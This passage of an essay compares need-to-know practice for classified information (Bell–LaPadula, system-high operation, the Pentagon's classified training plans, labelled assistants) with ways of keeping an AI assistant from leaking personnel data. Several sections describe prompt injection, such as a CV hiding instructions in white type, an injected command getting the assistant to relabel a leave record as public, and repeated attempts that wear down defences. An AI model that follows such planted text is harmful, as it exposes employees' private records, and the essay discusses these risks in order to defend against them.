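If the manager does learn about the post, the firm needs to know who else could have received the note and what went wrong. With filtered input, the log shows exactly who could have received it, because it lists the sessions that were given the note. A discreet assistant holds all 200 personnel records in every session, so any user could have received any record.

With label checks, the firm can look up each message, its label and the reason the code let it through. In Garby and colleagues' language, a program can override a label only with an explicit command that an auditor can find. They point out that FIDES, by contrast, can let a short answer through because it reveals little, and that nobody can tell from the run whether the release was intended or a leak.

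The records can then narrow down which component failed.

| What the records show | What probably failed |
|---|---|
| The manager's session received the note, against the rules | The filter or the login |
| The design let the session hold the note, and the reply stated it | The model's discretion |
| The code sent a message to someone who wasn't on its list | The label check |
| The manager was wrongly on the list | The labels or the policy |
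| Somebody approved the message | The approval step |
| None of the manager's sessions received the note | The weights, a shared store, or a source outside the assistant |

If the model leaks information it should have withheld, the firm still has to find out why. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes a model that followed an attacker's text from one with a fault in its weights. The firm can rerun the logged input several times with the suspicious passage and several times without it. If the leak occurs only with the passage, the cause was probably injection. The rerun requires the same version of the model, which a provider may have retired.

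A log that allows all this also contains the secrets, so the firm has to restrict it as tightly as the personnel files. For database fields, the log can record which version of which field each session received and leave out the values.

The hardest case is a manager working out what the note says from small differences across many shift plans. No single message breaks a rule, and a rerun would produce more plans that look harmless. If the design kept the note out of both the manager's sessions and the selection of data for them, the firm can use the log to rule this out. If the model had the note, the firm may never find out whether the manager learned it from the assistant or from a colleague.

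## How far need-to-know practice carries over to models

People were leaking confidential information long before AI assistants could. Nobody can log everything a person has learned, so governments protect secrets mainly by controlling both whom they trust and how much they tell them. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which set out US rules for classified information, a person may see a classified document only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need to know what it says.

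A clearance is an agency's finding that a person can be trusted to be discreet. Need to know is a separate decision that the person requires specific information for an official task. Even a general with the highest clearance has no right to browse the files of an operation other officers are running.

### What each requirement adds

Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, describes how the US military controlled secrets. Investigators checked people's backgrounds before granting clearance, more thoroughly for more sensitive secrets, and the law punished people who mishandled what they learned. Both lowered the chance that any one person would leak a secret. But few people needed every secret at their level, so the need-to-know rule also limited how many people learned each one, which made it easier to control.

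If each of *n* people leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table uses invented figures to show why a state would want both requirements.

| Chance that each person leaks | 1,000 people know | 20 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no vetting) | Almost 100% | 18% |
| 0.01% (careful vetting) | 9.5% | 0.2% |

Training an assistant to be discreet corresponds to vetting, and keeping data out of its sessions corresponds to telling fewer people.

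For some subjects, agencies decide in advance who needs to know by creating a compartment. Only people with separate approval for nuclear matters may read a document marked "SECRET, NUCLEAR", and a document marked with several compartments requires approval for all of them. For other subjects, whoever holds a document has to judge whether a cleared colleague needs it. The firm could divide its decisions similarly. Code would always keep salaries from the manager, while the director would decide case by case whether the manager needs to know why someone is away.

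The order also covers questions whose answers would reveal a secret. An agency may refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified. The firm's assistant could do much the same for posts at risk.

### No reading up, no writing down

By the late 1960s, researchers were putting these rules into mathematical form so that people with different clearances could share a computer. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, reported the first results of the best-known attempt. In the model they developed, a user's session has a level *a* and a set of compartments *c*, and a file has a level *b* and a set of compartments *d*. The session's label covers the file's label if

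*a* ≥ *b* and *c* ⊇ *d*

A session may read a file only if the session's label covers the file's. So a Top Secret session with no compartments can't read a file marked "CONFIDENTIAL, NUCLEAR", even though Top Secret is the higher level. A session may write to a file only if the file's label covers the session's, so nothing it has read can end up in a less protected file.

The ban on writing to a lower level is needed even when the people with access are trustworthy, because their software may not be. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* explains that on early shared computers, someone with a Secret clearance could use a Trojan horse, a program that secretly does something the user didn't ask for, to trick a Top Secret user into releasing secrets. The candidate's CV with instructions in white type works in much the same way. The director is loyal, but the assistant may follow the planted text.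 Under the Bell–LaPadula rules, a session at the level of the personnel files may read the CV but may not send anything to the candidate.

Applied strictly, the same rule would stop that session from telling the manager the return date. The model therefore allows for trusted subjects, programs or processes that may write to lower security levels because someone has judged that they won't leak secrets. Landwehr complains that the model gives little guidance on which ones to trust. He thinks its main fault is that it forbids many safe operations, so builders must either accept a very limited system or rely heavily on trusted programs.

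A discreet assistant is a trusted subject in this sense, and so is a database query that copies only the end date of each absence. But an auditor can read the query and see everything it could release, which isn't possible with the assistant.

McLean (1987) found another gap in the Bell–LaPadula rules. He described a computer, System Z, that lowers every label to the lowest level whenever someone asks for a file, and then grants the request. Nobody on System Z reads above their level or writes below it, so it meets the Bell–LaPadula definition of a secure system while protecting nothing. Some readers replied that Bell–LaPadula implicitly forbids changing the label of a file in use. McLean answered that it contains no such ban, and that a ban would make any system too restrictive. Somebody has to be able to change labels, but it shouldn't be the assistant. If an injected instruction can make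 the assistant relabel the leave record as public, every later check will let the record through.

### Four ways to share a computer

The Department of Defense's *Security Requirements for Automated Information Systems (AISs)* (1988) defined four modes for running a computer that holds secrets. The modes differ in what the computer's users have a right to see.

| Mode | Who may use the computer | A rough equivalent at the firm |
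|---|---|---|
| Dedicated | People who have clearance for everything on it and need to know all of it | An assistant for the HR director alone |
| System high | People who have clearance for everything on it but may need only part | One assistant for a whole personnel office |
| Partitioned | People who have the clearance level for everything but may lack approval for some compartments | The same assistant, with the restructuring papers added |
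| Multilevel | People who may lack clearance for some of what is on it | One assistant for the director, the manager and the recruiter |

Formal approval for a compartment is separate from clearance. In an example from *Part C*, a military training text, users of a dedicated computer that holds NATO secrets must have a Secret clearance, approval for the NATO material, and a need to know everything on the machine.

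System high is the simplest way to deal with mixed material. *Security, Continued*, another training text, explains that every computer and connected device must protect its data under the rules for the most secret material in the system, so a lunch menu on a Top Secret computer gets Top Secret protection. Under the 1988 directive, all output keeps the machine's highest classification until an authorised person reviews it, unless the machine meets a set standard for labelling its own output.

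The Pentagon had already used a more precise version of this idea. ADEPT-50, an operating system of the late 1960s, kept a "high-water mark" for each session. A new file received the highest level of anything the user had opened since logging in, along with all the compartments. The mark could only rise until the session ended, so files often got a higher classification than they needed. Landwehr warned that people would then routinely downgrade files, which would make mistakes and deliberate leaks harder to notice. The same problem arises in label checks on AI agents when labels can only accumulate.

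The system-high rule fits a language model better than an ordinary computer. If a clerk copies the project file from a computer that also holds the leave record, the copy contains nothing from the leave record, and treating it as secret is only a precaution. But when a model has read both files, any sentence it writes about the project may depend on the leave record, so treating that sentence as secret fairly reflects how it was produced.

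Human review is also less reliable for a model's output, because a secret can shape a text without appearing in it, as in Holtzman and West's stories.

By these definitions, the firm's shared assistant would run in multilevel mode. The directive set the required strength of a computer's protections by comparing its most sensitive data with its least trusted user. The firm's assistant would hold medical details while talking to an outside recruiter. Relying on discretion means relying on the model's own behaviour instead of those protections.

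The directive also describes periods processing, which avoids the problem. A computer handles secrets at one level for a set time. Before it starts work at another level, staff disconnect it from outside networks and purge it so that nobody can reconstruct the data. An assistant can switch from the director's session to the manager's in the same way, if software first clears the context, the saved notes and any shared store. The manager then starts with only what the manager may see.

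### Training a model on classified files

Purging a context doesn't remove anything from a model's weights. The Pentagon will have to deal with this if it goes ahead with a plan, reported by MIT Technology Review in March 2026, to have AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. According to The Decoder, models could previously read such data but not learn from it. The training would follow tests of how well the models do with unclassified material.

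Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says the training would take place in a data centre approved for classified projects. The Pentagon would remain the sole owner of the data, though in rare cases a company employee with a clearance might see some of it. The expected benefit is better answers about situations that resemble past events the public doesn't know about.

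Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that the training carries risks. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public than about secrets leaking between departments. A secure data centre helps keep the public out, but staff in other departments are meant to use the model. Suppose one department's reports name an informant. Analysts elsewhere who have the right clearance but no need to know the name might get it by asking the model about something related.

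Running the model at system high wouldn't prevent this, because that mode admits people who have clearance but no need to know. On an ordinary computer, file permissions can still keep them out of particular folders, but a trained model doesn't store what it learned in separate folders that can be restricted this way.

The 1988 directive had a stricter rule for disks and tapes, which kept the highest classification of anything ever stored on them until staff erased them by an approved method. If the Pentagon treated weights as a storage medium, a model trained on one compartment's files would belong to that compartment, and so would any model made by training it further. Erasing the material would be difficult, since unlearning methods often leave traces of it. The Pentagon could instead train a separate adapter for each compartment, or let models keep reading classified files without learning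 from them.

The Pentagon has since expanded access to models. On 1 May 2026, *Pentagon Reaches AI Deals For Classified Network Use* (Setty, 2026) reported agreements that let AI systems from Nvidia, Google, SpaceX and others into classified networks. These systems can be used there without being trained on classified files. Several smaller companies already help agencies use commercial models without exposing information to the wrong people. Nicolas Chaillan, whose company Ask Sage sells an AI platform to the military, told Fortune (2026) that this was probably a $2 billion market.

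### Military labels in a personal assistant

*enclawed* (Metere, 2026) also describes a version of OpenClaw modified to apply the Bell–LaPadula rules. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that connects language models to a person's chat apps and other services. In the modified version, each user and piece of data has a level, a set of compartments and any limits on release. An organisation can use ready-made levels for government, health care or finance, or define its own.

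In its strict setting, the assistant uses only models on the organisation's own machines and contacts only approved addresses. Metere warns that these controls miss some routes, such as a separate program the assistant starts, so a secure site also needs controls in the operating system.

The design assumes one user who holds the organisation's highest level of trust. That is close to dedicated mode, in which every user is allowed to see everything on the computer. It would suit the HR director but not the manager. The software has no identity system, so the firm would have to connect its own login system and attach the right label to every session. Moving data to a less trusted zone also requires a separate approved control, such as a queue for human review, and the return date would have to pass through it.

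A scanner searches outgoing text for access keys, card numbers and classification markings. Metere treats it as a backstop because it can't detect a paraphrase. Under the executive order, a paraphrase of classified information stays classified and must carry the original markings. Labels can enforce that rule because they depend on the text's source rather than its wording.

All 356 of the project's tests pass. They show that the code resists tampering, forged signatures and various known attacks, but they don't measure how often a model reveals one user's data to another. Metere says that the framework is not a security certification.

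Someone also has to attach the labels. Srivastav and colleagues consider it infeasible to split millions of mixed documents into open and restricted parts. The Obama administration's order gives much of that work to the office that produces the document, which must mark which portions are classified. Under the order, authors should, where practicable, put a small classified part in a separate addendum so that the rest can circulate. This doesn't help with the firm's old letters, but if personnel staff put the return date and the diagnosis in separate paragraphs from now on, a filter could pass on the date without interpreting the letter.

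### How a model differs from a cleared employee

Someone who asks a cleared official for the same secret in 500 different ways will probably be questioned by a security officer. An assistant usually has no memory of earlier sessions, so it may treat the 500th attempt like the first. Deep and colleagues' attacker needed this kind of repeated attempt to get past most defences. The firm can make up for this with ordinary software that counts refused requests and alerts the director.

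Identical copies of a model tend to fail together. Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 0.01% chance of leaking. The chance of at least one leak is about 9.5%, and if there is one, usually only one person is responsible. Now suppose 1,000 offices run identical copies of a model with the same instructions, and a certain attack has a 0.01% chance of working on that model. The attack will probably fail everywhere, but if it works in one office, it works in all of them. The average number of leaks is 0.1 in both cases. Vetting a model once covers every copy, which saves a lot of work, but any mistake in the vetting also applies to every copy.

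Punishment doesn't carry over to models. Officials who mishandle secrets can lose their access, their jobs and sometimes their freedom. A model has none of these to lose. Training can penalise leaks, as Srivastav and colleagues' did, but that shapes a habit beforehand and gives the model nothing to fear when the manager asks. Penalties can still influence the company that sells the model and the person who sets its permissions.

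A secret is much easier to take back from a model than from an official. A retired official remembers secrets for life, so the state has to rely on a nondisclosure agreement. An assistant loses information once software deletes it from the context, provided that no notes or logs survive where the assistant can read them. A firm can therefore show a model a salary for ten minutes and then delete the figure, which it can't do with a clerk.

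Need-to-know limits can be much narrower for a model than for a person. Employees work badly if someone has to brief them fully before every task, so governments tell them more than each task requires and rely on their discretion. A model needs a new briefing every session anyway, so telling it more than the task requires would mean accepting the risk of wide knowledge without the practical reason for it.

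### When harmless facts become secret together

In Landwehr's example, a picture of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon" could each be unclassified separately, but together they might be Top Secret. The executive order allows officials to classify such a compilation if it reveals a connection that none of the items reveals alone and that would itself qualify as a secret.

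The Bell–LaPadula rules don't detect these cases. A text that combines two sources takes the higher of their levels, so combining two unclassified sources gives an unclassified text. Label checks at the firm would likewise let the manager read a text that draws on the team budget and the finance guide, even if that text reveals the medical leave.

With paper documents, a person has to put a compilation together, and Landwehr makes that person and their security officer responsible for classifying it properly. He recognized in 1981 that a single database query could combine more sources than anyone could by hand. An assistant may create a new compilation with every answer, and security officers won't see most of them. The clues an assistant combines can also come from separate sessions, as in the MemJoin tests.

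When the firm knows that two documents are connected in this way, it can have code treat a session that has read both as though it had read the leave record. The director could still ask the assistant to explain the overspend, but the code would stop the explanation from going to the whole team. Like the executive order, this depends on somebody noticing the connection first.

### The cost of telling too few people, or too many

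Need-to-know rules can keep information from someone who would recognise its importance. The 9/11 Commission described such a failure in its 2004 report. The CIA had learned by early 2000 that one future hijacker held a US visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI began searching for them only in late August 2001. The Commission objected that need-to-know rules assume someone can tell in advance who will need a piece of information, and urged agencies to share more.

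Like need-to-know practice, a filter relies on someone foreseeing who will need which information. The firm's rules kept information about a forklift driver's medicine out of the rota because nobody had foreseen that the person planning shifts might need it.

Wide access has also done damage. The Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* notes that WikiLeaks published more than 600,000 classified Defense Department documents. Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, supplied much of the classified material that made WikiLeaks famous. Neither the clearance process nor the threat of prison prevented the leak. Manning could leak so much because the analyst's access went far beyond what the job required.

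These two cases show that sharing secrets widely and compartmenting them fail in different ways, so a firm that has just suffered one kind of failure should be careful not to overcorrect. They don't show how widely a government should share secrets, because both are famous because something went badly wrong, and nobody can count the attacks that sharing prevented or the leaks that compartments prevented.

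The Obama administration's order tries to limit both kinds. It requires agencies to make classified information as accessible as possible to people who meet all three conditions. In a life-threatening emergency, an agency may tell someone who isn't eligible, but it must tell as few people as little as possible and promptly report the disclosure to the office that produced the information. The firm could let a personnel officer release a safety warning in the same way, with a record of who received it.

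A model could also look for connections across all of an agency's compartments with less risk than a person. Giving a person that job means one more person knows everything and could disclose it. A model could do the job in a closed session, like the one that would check the firm's rota against its personnel files, and lose the data when the session ended. Its report would remain as secret as the most secret file it had read until a person reviewed it. The reviewer would need clearance for everything in the session, and few enough reports to read each one properly.
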